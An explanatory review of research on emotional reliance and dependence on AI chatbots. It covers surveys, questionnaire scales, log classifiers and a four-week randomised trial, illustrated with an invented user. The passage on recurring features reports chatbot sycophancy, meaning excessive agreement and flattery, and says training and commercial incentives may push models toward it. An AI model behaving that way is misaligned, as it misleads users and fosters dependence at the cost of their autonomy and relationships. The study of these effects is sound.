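# When helpful or friendly AI chatbots lead to long-term dependence

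## What reliance, dependence and prosocial effects mean

AI chatbots are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most users have a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A smaller number use a companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, designed for an ongoing personal relationship. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Some users come to rely on a chatbot in ways they find hard to undo, while others use the same product for years and benefit from it.

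Carol, an invented user, does the accounts for a building firm. In January she starts using ChatGPT to draft emails to suppliers. In March she quarrels with her sister and asks the chatbot to help her apologise, describing the whole quarrel to explain what the apology is for. It replies with a draft and a couple of sentences about how painful the argument must have been. She writes back about those sentences. By August, when something upsets her, she opens the chatbot before she rings anyone.

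Carol never went looking for a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that hers is the typical route. They compare it to the way coworkers become friends: they work together, one of them mentions something personal, and the other responds kindly. Part of their evidence comes from a Reddit forum about AI companions, where many members had not set out to find one. People who post in such a forum are the ones who drifted furthest, so the analysis shows that some people take this route but gives little indication of how many people who use a chatbot to draft emails do.

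Carol has relied on the chatbot since January. Reliance means regularly turning to a chatbot for something one needs, and it is neither good nor bad in itself. Since the spring she has also shown emotional reliance, which is turning to it for comfort or to manage her feelings. The story so far doesn't settle whether any of the following apply to her:

- Attachment is a bond in which someone seeks closeness to a particular figure, takes comfort from it and feels distress at losing it. If Carol would be just as content with Gemini, she isn't attached to ChatGPT, however often she uses it. A common sign of attachment is separation distress, meaning sadness or longing when contact ends or is about to end.
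- Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Researchers usually score it by questionnaire.
- Dependence is reliance that is hard to reduce, causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable, or crowds out other sources of help. Any one of these is enough.

Emotional reliance, attachment and dependence don't always occur together in real users. One respondent to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey run at Elon University, described venting suicidal feelings to AI and added, "I don't feel a relationship with it." This person relied on AI emotionally in a very serious matter but recognised no attachment to it. Someone could also be attached without being dependent. For example, a man might name his companion, chat with it for twenty minutes on Sundays and be sad to lose it, while the rest of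 his week is unchanged.

Dependence doesn't require any feeling for the chatbot. Carol would be dependent if she could no longer write to a supplier unaided, even if she had never mentioned her sister. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), which reports another Elon poll, found that 39% of people who use large language models (the systems behind chatbots) thought they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Someone can also be dependent without problematic use, for example if the chatbot has replaced every other confidant but their work, sleep and money are all fine. The distinction is least clear when use is problematic but may not be dependence. A person who stays up until three every night playing out stories with a chatbot, and can't stop, has problematic use. Calling it dependence implies that the chatbot supplies something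 the person needs, which may not be true of a pastime.

### When reliance becomes too much

Suppose the chatbot drafts an email offering a supplier payment in 60 days, the contract says 30, and Carol sends it. She has relied on the chatbot too much, and anyone with the contract can check. In research on AI-assisted decisions the threshold is about that clear, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out: overreliance there means going along with an answer that is mistaken or does damage. (The test does miss something. A user who accepts only correct answers can still lose the ability to produce them.)

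There is no agreed standard for emotional support, and no principled way to decide how many hours or messages of it from a chatbot are too many. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat reliance as excessive when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy.

For Carol, compulsion would mean opening the chatbot in meetings after resolving not to. Liking, the pleasure an experience gives, is different from wanting, the drive to seek it again, so she might reach for the chats more and more while enjoying them less. Exclusivity would mean that she no longer tells her sister or anyone else what is wrong. Loss of autonomy would mean asking the chatbot whether she is right to be angry and treating its answer as final. Nguyen and colleagues found real users doing something similar, asking a companion app whether they were "overthinking" a worry about a relationship.

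None of these works as a test in the way a wrong answer does. Many people take all their troubles to a spouse or defer to a therapist, and nobody thinks them ill. Exclusivity looks worrying mainly when it comes from displacement, when the chatbot gets time or trust that would otherwise have gone to people or other activities. To know that, a researcher has to know what the user's life was like before the chatbot, or would have been like without it. One Elon respondent, isolated by poor health, relies on AI "to fulfill my social needs", but that doesn't show whether the AI displaced anyone, since there may have been nobody to displace.

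Nguyen and colleagues coded 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. They found at least one behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the histories, but this is not an estimate of how many users were dependent. The most common behaviours were treating the AI as a genuine companion (58 histories) and talking about one's private life (35), and the researchers say that intimacy with an AI can be meaningful without undermining anyone's well-being. The behaviours closest to the definition were rare. Users claimed that the AI was uniquely able to meet their needs in five histories, said they didn't need to talk to other people in five, and returned compulsively in one.

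Compulsive returns may also be more common than the single case in the donated histories suggests, because people who reopen an app at three in the morning seldom type that they are doing so, and many of the histories were short. Questionnaires and automated classifiers of chat logs each pick up some of what is hard to see in a transcript.

Nguyen and colleagues also treated harm as separate from reliance, and found harm linked to the AI relationship in 10.5% of the histories. In their account, a user can rely on a chatbot to manage feelings without thinking of it as a relationship, can have such a relationship without overrelying on the chatbot, and can be harmed without showing any of the overreliant behaviours.

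### Feeling better and doing better by other people

A prosocial effect leaves the user more connected to other people or more willing to treat them well. Feeling better after a chat is a different outcome. Carol may feel better after talking through the quarrel with her sister, but if she then lets the matter drop, the two are still not speaking. If the chatbot's draft leads her to call her sister, that is a prosocial effect, even if she dreads the call and feels miserable that evening.

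Surveys mostly measure how users feel. In Elon's sample of people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 77% often or sometimes felt better afterwards. In the same sample, 53% turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and that advice could help or hurt those relationships. In Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, Florence Enock, lead author of a British survey, raised the open question of when such support complements human relationships and when it risks replacing them.

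In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference was still there two weeks after they had gone back to using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. This is surprising because 84.4% of participants mostly used AI for productivity. Participants explained that without the chatbot, they asked other people for help.

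The statistical evidence for the loneliness result isn't overwhelming, and participants knew when they had given up ChatGPT, so their expectations may have affected their answers. Still, the experiment shows why satisfaction is a poor guide to an assistant's social effects. An assistant can be useful every time and also remove the small reasons for asking a colleague. Carol's January emails may have reduced her contact with colleagues before she ever mentioned her sister.

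### The features that recur

*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of digital companionship, found that chatbots marketed as assistants and those marketed as companions share most of the features that draw people in. The features that matter in both are constant availability, warmth, agreement, memory of past chats and lack of judgement.

Availability counts for most at bad moments. As Shi and colleagues note, people tend to need support late at night, during work hours or straight after a conflict, when friends are asleep, busy or on the other side of the quarrel. Lack of judgement lowers a different cost. Confiding in a friend risks embarrassment, or being a burden, and 39% of Elon's respondents had told AI things they would not tell other people. (It doesn't work for everyone: 17% at least sometimes came away feeling judged.)

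A chatbot is warm when it picks up on a user's feelings and responds kindly. In the Elon survey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Warmth alone is not relationship-seeking, which is chatbot behaviour that invites a bond, such as claiming feelings, disclosing a personal life or showing investment in the user. A chatbot can reply kindly about Carol's quarrel without telling her that it missed her.

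Distressed people often hope for agreement, and 55% of the Elon respondents said AI validated their feelings. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees, flatters or approves more than is warranted, and 35% of respondents thought theirs agreed with them too much at times. These effects build up when a chatbot remembers past chats. By August, Carol no longer has to explain who her sister is. This saves her effort, but it also makes talking to any new person or chatbot slower by comparison. For this reason, Shi and colleagues would limit memory across emotionally supportive chats. They argue more generally that the steadiness of AI support makes it harder to go back to people, who are sometimes tired or distracted.

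Some of the warmth and agreement comes from preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two or more answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use many of these picks to train a second model that predicts raters' preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Raters usually judge a single exchange. If Carol complains about her sister, they may well prefer an answer that takes her side to one that asks how her sister saw things, without finding out which would have done Carol more good. Training can therefore make a chatbot more agreeable even if nobody at the company is trying to keep users hooked. Shi and colleagues put more weight on commercial motives, arguing that companies' gains from time spent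 and return visits push training towards flattery. Both explanations could be true, but the remedies differ, because better ratings would help with the first problem and do little about the second.

### How many people use chatbots this way

Figures in recent surveys range from 4% to about a third, and most of the difference comes from what each survey counts and which group of people the percentage is based on.

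Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly one in five chatbot users used them for emotional support or advice. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over.

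Elon's headline figure from May 2026 is much higher than Pew's: 27% of internet-using adults had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the past six months. But those purposes include amusing oneself, which 66% of that group had done. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, 32% had discussed their feelings and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Those are about 10%, 9% and 5% of all internet-using adults, which is close to what Pew found.

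Wording also affects how close people appear to feel to their chatbots. In the Elon sample, 31% considered their chatbot a friend when asked directly, but only 17% of the same people picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante" from a choice of descriptions, while 45% picked "just a tool" (Rainie and Husser 2026, full survey tables). If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 11% chose AI over friends and family.

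Other surveys are consistent with this, though their categories are broad. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that one in three UK citizens had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. Nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025). *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* found that 29.3% of 584 adult users of generative AI had sought emotional support or coping advice from it, including 47.0% of those in severe distress.

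Young people who get company from AI mostly have company from people too. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least three in four of those with an AI companion also have such a friend. Data on Carol's habit of going to the chatbot first is harder to find. Kim Da-un's *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people", 2026) reports that in a poll of 1,110 young South Korean job seekers, 26% took a worry to generative AI first, compared with 31% who went to friends and 18% to family. The poll's sample was not representative.

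Emotional support makes up a far smaller share of conversations than the share of people who report using AI for it. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. These figures are compatible with the surveys. If Carol sends 500 messages a month and ten are about her sister, she counts as a person who uses AI for emotional support, even though 98% of her messages are about something else. Her request for an apology text might well be classified as "writing" instead.

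## How dependence on a chatbot is measured

The surveys would count Carol among the people who use AI for emotional support, but they wouldn't show whether she is dependent on it. To find out, researchers can ask her, watch what she does, or search her chats for signs of dependence. Each method covers a different part of the definition. Carol can say in a questionnaire that she has tried to cut back and failed. Her usage record would show that her hours didn't fall, but not that she wanted them to. Her chats might include a remark about needing the chatbot, but they wouldn't show whether she also rang her sister that evening.

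### Questionnaires modelled on addiction

Several of the questionnaires borrow from research on addiction. Sen-Chi Yu and two colleagues published one of these, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, in 2024, and other research teams have since adopted it. Its 11 statements follow the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Those criteria grew out of earlier ones for substance and behavioural disorders. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) lists the features such measures share: thinking constantly about the activity, feeling discomfort without it (withdrawal), needing more of it for the same satisfaction (tolerance), losing control of the time spent on it, doing worse at work or with other people, losing interest in other pleasures, and using it to escape a bad mood.

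Suh and colleagues gave participants a version of Yu's questionnaire. Participants rated how much they agreed that thoughts of chatbots linger in their minds, that they often open one without meaning to, and that they spend more and more time with it. Other statements cover putting off necessary tasks, losing sleep, hiding how much they use chatbots from family, friends or a therapist, and turning to the chatbot when they feel helpless or anxious. Yu's original also includes statements about feeling anxious and irritable without access and about trying and failing to cut down.

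In the original version, people rate each of the 11 statements from 1 to 4, and their score is the sum, so it ranges from 11 to 44. Suppose Carol gives a 3 for turning to the chatbot when anxious, a 2 for opening it without meaning to, a 2 for spending more time on it, and a 1 for each of the other eight. Her score is 3 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 15. That is typical of Yu's sample, where the median was 13, the mean 15.9 and the 90th percentile 26, according to figures that Suh and colleagues reproduce. Most people disagreed with nearly every statement, and a few scored much higher.

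Someone who gives a 4 for having tried to cut down and failed, a 2 for being irritable without access, and a 1 for each of the other nine statements also scores 15. This person fits the definition of dependence because of one answer, while Carol may not fit it at all. The sum is a reasonable gauge of how much trouble someone reports with their use, which is roughly what "problematic use" means, but it's a poor test for dependence. Suh and colleagues left out the statements about cutting down and irritability because each overlapped with an item in another questionnaire they were using. That avoids counting the same thing twice, but their problematic-use score then lacks the two statements most directly relevant to dependence.

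Some of the other statements can be true of someone who isn't dependent. Carol started using ChatGPT in January and spends more time on it by August, as would anyone still discovering what a new tool can do. Gaming researchers can treat increasing hours as a hint of tolerance because players get nothing else done in that time, but the extra hours with a chatbot may be spent on paid work.

Yu and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with depression and psychological distress, which suggests that the scale measures more than heavy use. But part of that association comes from the scale itself, because one of its statements is about feeling helpless or anxious.

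It is also unclear whether the 11 statements measure one thing. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave a translation to 301 adults and found that a single underlying quantity explained the pattern of answers poorly. One common index of fit (the CFI) was 0.819, where 0.90 is the usual minimum, and a measure of error (the RMSEA) was 0.178, where 0.08 is the usual maximum. Tiring and İslamoğlu nevertheless call the Turkish version valid and point to its high internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91). But a high alpha mostly shows that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, which can happen even when a scale mixes several related problems. The sample may partly explain the poor fit, since 35% of the participants reported zero hours of ChatGPT use and so can't have had much problematic use to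 report.

### Needing it for decisions, needing it for company

Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, thought that a measure of chatbot dependence shouldn't be based on addiction. People turn to chatbots for efficiency, reassurance or help with thinking, and clinical criteria might label helpful use a disorder. So the researchers wrote 26 new statements about decisions, productivity, personal relevance and one-sided emotional bonds, and gave them to 526 UK adults. They dropped seven statements at the first check because people who seemed more dependent overall weren't consistently more likely to endorse them. They used half the sample to find which of the remaining statements clustered together and the other half to confirm the result.

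The final version has twelve statements in two groups of six. The group for instrumental dependency includes feeling less confident about decisions without the chatbot, feeling uneasy deciding without it, and turning to it for decisions one could make alone with some effort. The group for relationship dependency includes sharing one's private life with it, treating it as a genuine companion, and needing other people less because it eases loneliness. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option. One statement, that the chatbot is solely a tool, is scored in reverse, so a 6 counts as a 1, a 5 as a 2, and so on. The ratings in each group add up to a score between 6 and 36.

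The two scores distinguish people whom a single total would group together. Someone who can't choose a supplier without ChatGPT, but would never tell it about a quarrel, scores high on instrumental dependency and low on relationship dependency. On average, people in the UK sample rated the statement that the chatbot was their go-to for decisions at 3.9 (close to "somewhat agree"), and the statement that it reduced their need to talk to others at 2.1 ("disagree"). A two-factor model fitted the answers far better than a one-factor model. The factors have a correlation of about 0.7, though, so people who depend on a chatbot in one way often depend on it in the other.

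Yankouskaya and colleagues found that scores on an established internet addiction test were more closely related to instrumental dependency than to relationship dependency (p = .006 for the difference). But *Uncovering the nexus between attitudes toward LLMs* sorted users into profiles by their two scores and found more depression and anxiety in the group with higher relationship dependency. Because it measured users at a single point in time, it doesn't show which came first. Lonely or depressed people might well confide in a chatbot more, even if confiding does them no harm.

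The scale has weaknesses of its own. Two of the six relationship statements open with the same words about feeling less alone, and they dominate the factor, so part of the subscale's high consistency (an alpha of 0.91) comes from asking nearly the same question twice. One of these two statements also combines two claims, so it has no clear answer for a user who feels less alone because of the chatbot but still wants to talk to her friends just as much. Agreeing that it is more rewarding to complete tasks with a chatbot counts towards instrumental dependency, but users might agree simply because they find it a good tool.

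A more serious problem is that almost nothing in LLM-D12 is about control. Yankouskaya and colleagues tested a statement about keeping to the time one had planned to spend, and reworded it after a pilot with 27 people to make it less confrontational, but dropped it at the first check along with six others. The closest statement left is about not noticing how much time has passed. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) presents this as a strength, arguing that the scale is meant to measure habit and emotional reliance, and that relapse and total loss of control belong in clinical tools. But a person who keeps trying to stop and can't is a central case of dependence by any definition, and LLM-D12 could easily miss them.

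Translation adds another problem. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026)<br>

the relationship statements varied in strength from one language version to another, though the two-part structure held. People who reject a particular sentence about closeness may still treat the chatbot as a social partner and simply put it differently, as the Spanish validation points out. So a lower relationship score in Madrid than in Manchester might come from the wording.

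No questionnaire has an agreed score above which a person is dependent. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* shows how arbitrary a threshold can be. In it, a score is "high" if it falls in the top quarter of the sample. A quarter of the researchers would have landed in the high band whether they were all struggling or all fine. (The paper does present the scale as a screening tool and says that a high score isn't a diagnosis.)

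Another approach is to adapt a questionnaire about dependence on other people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a pair of studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, measured emotional dependence in a 981-person trial with nine items, each on a 5-point scale. They used separate questionnaires for loneliness, contact with other people and problematic use. Separate scores can show that someone has become both less lonely and more dependent, which a single "well-being" score would hide.

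### What people do

People forget, flatter themselves or fail to notice a habit, so researchers also look at behaviour. Time spent is the easiest thing to count because the company already has the figures. Phang and colleagues found that very heavy use was associated with more self-reported signs of dependence. But time spent doesn't show why someone uses a chatbot. A person could spend six hours using ChatGPT to prepare accounts, and only ten minutes on the night they most need comfort. In a one-year study by Suh and colleagues, using AI to manage feelings was a better indicator of problematic use than frequency of use.

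Return visits are more informative if the record includes when they happened. Someone who reopens the app four minutes after closing it, or after every argument, looks more compulsive than someone who opens it at nine each weekday. Seeing such a pattern takes weeks of data, which donated chats rarely provide. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 63 donors had files with usable timestamps. Their median history covered about two and a half hours and contained two sessions, so for half of them there was hardly any chance to observe a habit. The mean was 92 days because a few people had very long histories.

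Behavioural economists measure wanting more directly, by seeing what other rewards people will give up to get something. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of young adults in Bogotá in which, under certain conditions, using generative AI had a higher reinforcing value than money. But such choices depend heavily on what the person needs that day. A student with an essay due tomorrow might reasonably prefer an hour of ChatGPT to a small payment.

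In a gentler test, researchers tell participants at the end of a study that the chatbot is going away and let them choose whether to say goodbye to it. A four-week experiment with a friendship-seeking chatbot used this test. Saying goodbye serves no practical purpose, so people who do it probably feel some attachment to the chatbot, though politeness may also play a part. Their choice doesn't show that they will have difficulty once the chatbot is gone.

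The most direct test of dependence is to take the chatbot away. Carol might be irritable for a day and then ask a colleague to check her emails, or she might put off writing to suppliers until access returns. If she opens Gemini within the hour, she may well be dependent on having some chatbot. In Zhao and colleagues' two-week experiment, participants asked other people for help instead, so the chatbot was evidently replaceable for many of them. Experiments like this probably understate dependence, since anyone who can't face two weeks without a chatbot is unlikely to sign up. Shutdowns affect all users, including the most attached. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. But a shutdown has no assigned comparison group, and the users who describe their grief may not be typical.

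### Searching the chats

Unlike questionnaires, chat logs don't rely on people to remember or admit anything. There are far too many logs for people to read, so Phang and colleagues used a language model to analyze over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any human seeing the text.

The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a question put to a language model about a piece of conversation. For example, the model is given a few messages, with the last one marked, and asked whether the chatbot has used a pet name such as "honey". It answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers cover a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. Twenty narrower ones detect specific behaviours, 12 by the user, six by the chatbot and two in the exchange between them. To save computation, a narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one has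 returned a "yes". Otherwise the system records a "no" for the narrow one.

If the broad classifiers miss a conversation, the narrow ones are not run on it. The potential-dependence classifier concerns reliance on the chatbot for emotional validation or support, so Carol could lose the ability to write a business email without setting it off. A long conversation offers more chances for a false alarm, which Phang and colleagues acknowledge and correct for in a separate analysis. They analyzed only English conversations and checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and don't claim precision about any single conversation.

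The main analysis covered users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any day counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study. A random sample of voice users served as a comparison. Power users set off every classifier more often than the comparison group, and the one for pet names more than twice as often.

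The differences within the heavy group were much larger. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered each classifier, for the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the share was below 1% for most people. An average over all users would have nearly hidden the top tenth, where the share rose steeply and passed half for a small number of people.

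They also followed the power users over time, fitting a straight line to each person's daily rate for each classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small minority rose. That is some evidence against the idea that heavy use steadily turns into emotional use. But the analysis covered only the people with at least 14 days of activity, about half of the group, and it couldn't separate the chatbot's influence from events in people's lives, such as a divorce.

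Phang and colleagues could compare the classifiers' results with self-reports for about 400 survey respondents who spoke mostly English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, and more of their conversations contained affection or requests for support. This suggests some agreement between the two measures, although considering a chatbot a friend is not the same as depending on it. The full survey, with 4,076 responses, gave less cause for concern than the logs. Power users differed only slightly from the comparison group in how they described ChatGPT, and only a minority in both groups thought of it as a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared on the website, whereas Advanced Voice Mode had started out on phones, so it may have missed some of the heaviest voice users.

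None of this applies directly to people who use text chat. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers activated three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats.

### Counting rare users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to it. By comparison, one in ten American adults told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. OpenAI's estimate measures attachment, so it doesn't show how many users are dependent.

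Anything this rare is hard to detect, even with a good classifier. Here is an illustrative example, with invented accuracy figures. Suppose that 0.15% of users really are highly attached, that a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity), and that it correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). In a million users:

- 1,500 are highly attached. The classifier flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
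- 998,500 are not. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,985 people.
- It flags 11,335 people in total, and 1,350 / 11,335 is about 12%.

So about seven out of eight flags are wrong. If the company messaged all 11,335 flagged people about their attachment to ChatGPT, nearly 10,000 of them would get the message by mistake.

The example also shows why a raw count of flags is not an estimate of prevalence, since the classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true figure. A statistician who knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, but a small error in the assumed specificity changes the result greatly. If she assumes that specificity is 98.9% when it is really 99%, her estimate falls from 0.15% to about 0.04%, and if she assumes 99.1%, it rises to about 0.26%. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point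 takes many thousands of carefully labelled conversations, so small published percentages should have wide error bars.

The same classifier is much more reliable when high attachment is common. In a group where 10% of people are highly attached, about 91% of its flags are correct. This is a good reason to study heavy users separately, as Phang and colleagues did, and to be wary of applying the classifier to everyone.

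OpenAI also runs an emotional reliance test on its new models. The test grades the models' replies, so a good score is evidence that a model responds well to users who seem to rely on it too much. It doesn't measure how many such users there are, or whether better replies make them less dependent.

### Reading donated chats closely

Human readers can code a small collection of chats. Nguyen and colleagues had five annotators apply their list of 14 overreliance behaviours to the 114 donated companion histories. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The share of histories is higher because one such message is enough for a whole history to count, and it grows as histories get longer.

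Nguyen and colleagues coded overreliance and harm separately, so they could test whether the two occurred together. Defining overreliance as harmful reliance would have made the link true by definition. The two often did occur together, but no single behaviour reliably went with harm. The same behaviour looked more serious when the user was also distressed, deferred to the AI's judgement or had nobody else to turn to. The researchers therefore recommend that companies respond to recurring combinations of behaviours rather than to single messages.

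Such recommendations are practical only if software can detect the behaviours. Nguyen and colleagues tested openly available language models against the annotators' labels, and the models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration. This is promising, but the count is generous because a company has to choose its configuration before it knows which one will work. Several behaviours also appeared in only a handful of users, so it is uncertain how well the models would detect them in other people.

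The donors were a self-selected group. Of 303 companion-app users in an earlier survey, 167 agreed to share their chats, and 37 of those sent only screenshots, which the researchers couldn't use. People who are ashamed of their chats are presumably less likely to share them, while people who are proud of the relationship may be more likely to, so it's hard to say which way the sample is biased.

### Whether to call it addiction

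Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the word "addiction" without reservation in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. Their three types are escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which the user can't stop asking questions. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, they analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments and found users describing recognised symptoms of behavioural addiction, such as preoccupation with a chatbot and repeated failures to quit.

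Others think the evidence doesn't yet justify the word "addiction". *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, published in the journal *Addictive Behaviors*, counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. It argues that a behaviour should be called an addiction only when there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning, and that research on chatbots hasn't provided this evidence. The paper describes these scales as part of a history of treating everyday behaviour as illness. A scale adapted from drug addiction will produce "addiction" scores for any popular activity, because people can always rate how much they think about it.

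The Reddit posts answer part of this objection. Someone who deletes and reinstalls an app five times has impaired control, regardless of where a questionnaire came from. But the posts come from people who went online to discuss a problem, and no clinician examined them, so the posts can establish that such cases exist but not that there is a disorder. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is currently no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Some of the studies it covers apply the DSM-5 criteria to AI directly, while others adapt definitions from problematic internet, social media or gaming use, so two papers on "AI addiction" may be about quite different people.

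Yankouskaya and colleagues agree with the critics that clinical criteria fit chatbots badly, and that dependency needn't mean that anything is wrong with a person. But they think dependency is still worth measuring, because a level of reliance that causes no trouble in one setting can become a problem in another. For example, if Carol can no longer write to a supplier without ChatGPT, no psychiatrist would diagnose her, and her reliance will hardly matter until her firm blocks the site or she applies for a job with a written test.

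The critics seem right to be cautious about the word "addiction", which implies a disorder and perhaps a treatment. Neither high scores nor long hours are enough to establish a disorder, but chatbot use can be harmful without one. A company deciding whether its chatbot should claim to miss people needs to know whether they find it harder to leave and whether staying makes them worse off, not whether they meet a clinical threshold.

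## Twenty-eight days of ordinary ChatGPT use

Questionnaires and chat logs can't show whether ChatGPT has made Carol worse off, because they don't show how her year would have gone if she had used it differently. An experiment can get closer, because researchers randomly assign people to different ways of using a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment of this kind, the 981-person trial mentioned earlier, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Phang and colleagues also describe the trial alongside their analysis of ChatGPT's logs. Fang and Liu's conclusions changed a good deal between the first version of their paper and the revision.

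### What the participants did

Each participant used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text only, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person one of three conversation types. People in the personal group received a daily prompt to discuss something about themselves, people in the non-personal group received daily prompts on other subjects, and people in the open-ended group could talk about whatever they liked. Together, the modes and conversation types made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

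The questionnaires measured the trial's four outcomes: loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. OpenAI said the trial was preregistered and was meant to identify how types of use and features such as voice affect people.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that draws on the same trial, reports that 71% of participants had never used a companion chatbot and that about half had typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week. The participants' average age was 40. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 were included in the analysis, mostly because the others missed daily tasks or surveys. People who found the daily chats tiresome could easily drop out, so the results describe those who were willing to continue for a month.

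The conversation types changed what people talked about. An automated classifier labeled 43.1% of conversations in the personal group as being about emotional support and empathy, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended group and almost none in the non-personal group.

But participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, which comes to about two and a half hours over the whole month. Their scores for emotional dependence were low. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for two hours every night passes that monthly total on the second evening, and the trial provides little evidence about what happens to that person by the end of a year.

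### Two versions of the results

In the first version, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users initially seemed to do better than text users on loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. They also linked personal conversations to slightly more loneliness and somewhat less dependence than open-ended ones, and non-personal conversations to more dependence among heavy users.

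The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, from October 2025, includes none of these differences. The researchers detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions, even though people and the chatbot behaved differently across them. The abstract still includes the finding that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to score higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

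The earlier claims warranted caution anyway. Several of them compared heavy users in one condition with heavy users in another, and random assignment doesn't make that comparison fair, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. There were also many possible comparisons. The three modes form three pairs, as do the three conversation types, so four outcomes give 24 simple comparisons, even without considering how heavily people used the chatbot. If none of the conditions had any effect, a researcher who accepted every result with p below 0.05 would still expect about one false finding (24 × 0.05 = 1.2).

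Voice and topic may still make a difference despite the finding of "no significant effects", because the trial could have missed small ones. By a rough calculation, with about 327 people in each mode, a comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 × √(2/327), or about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make the comparison somewhat more sensitive, and correcting for multiple comparisons would make it less so. A large effect of voice on loneliness is therefore unlikely at this dose, but the trial could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

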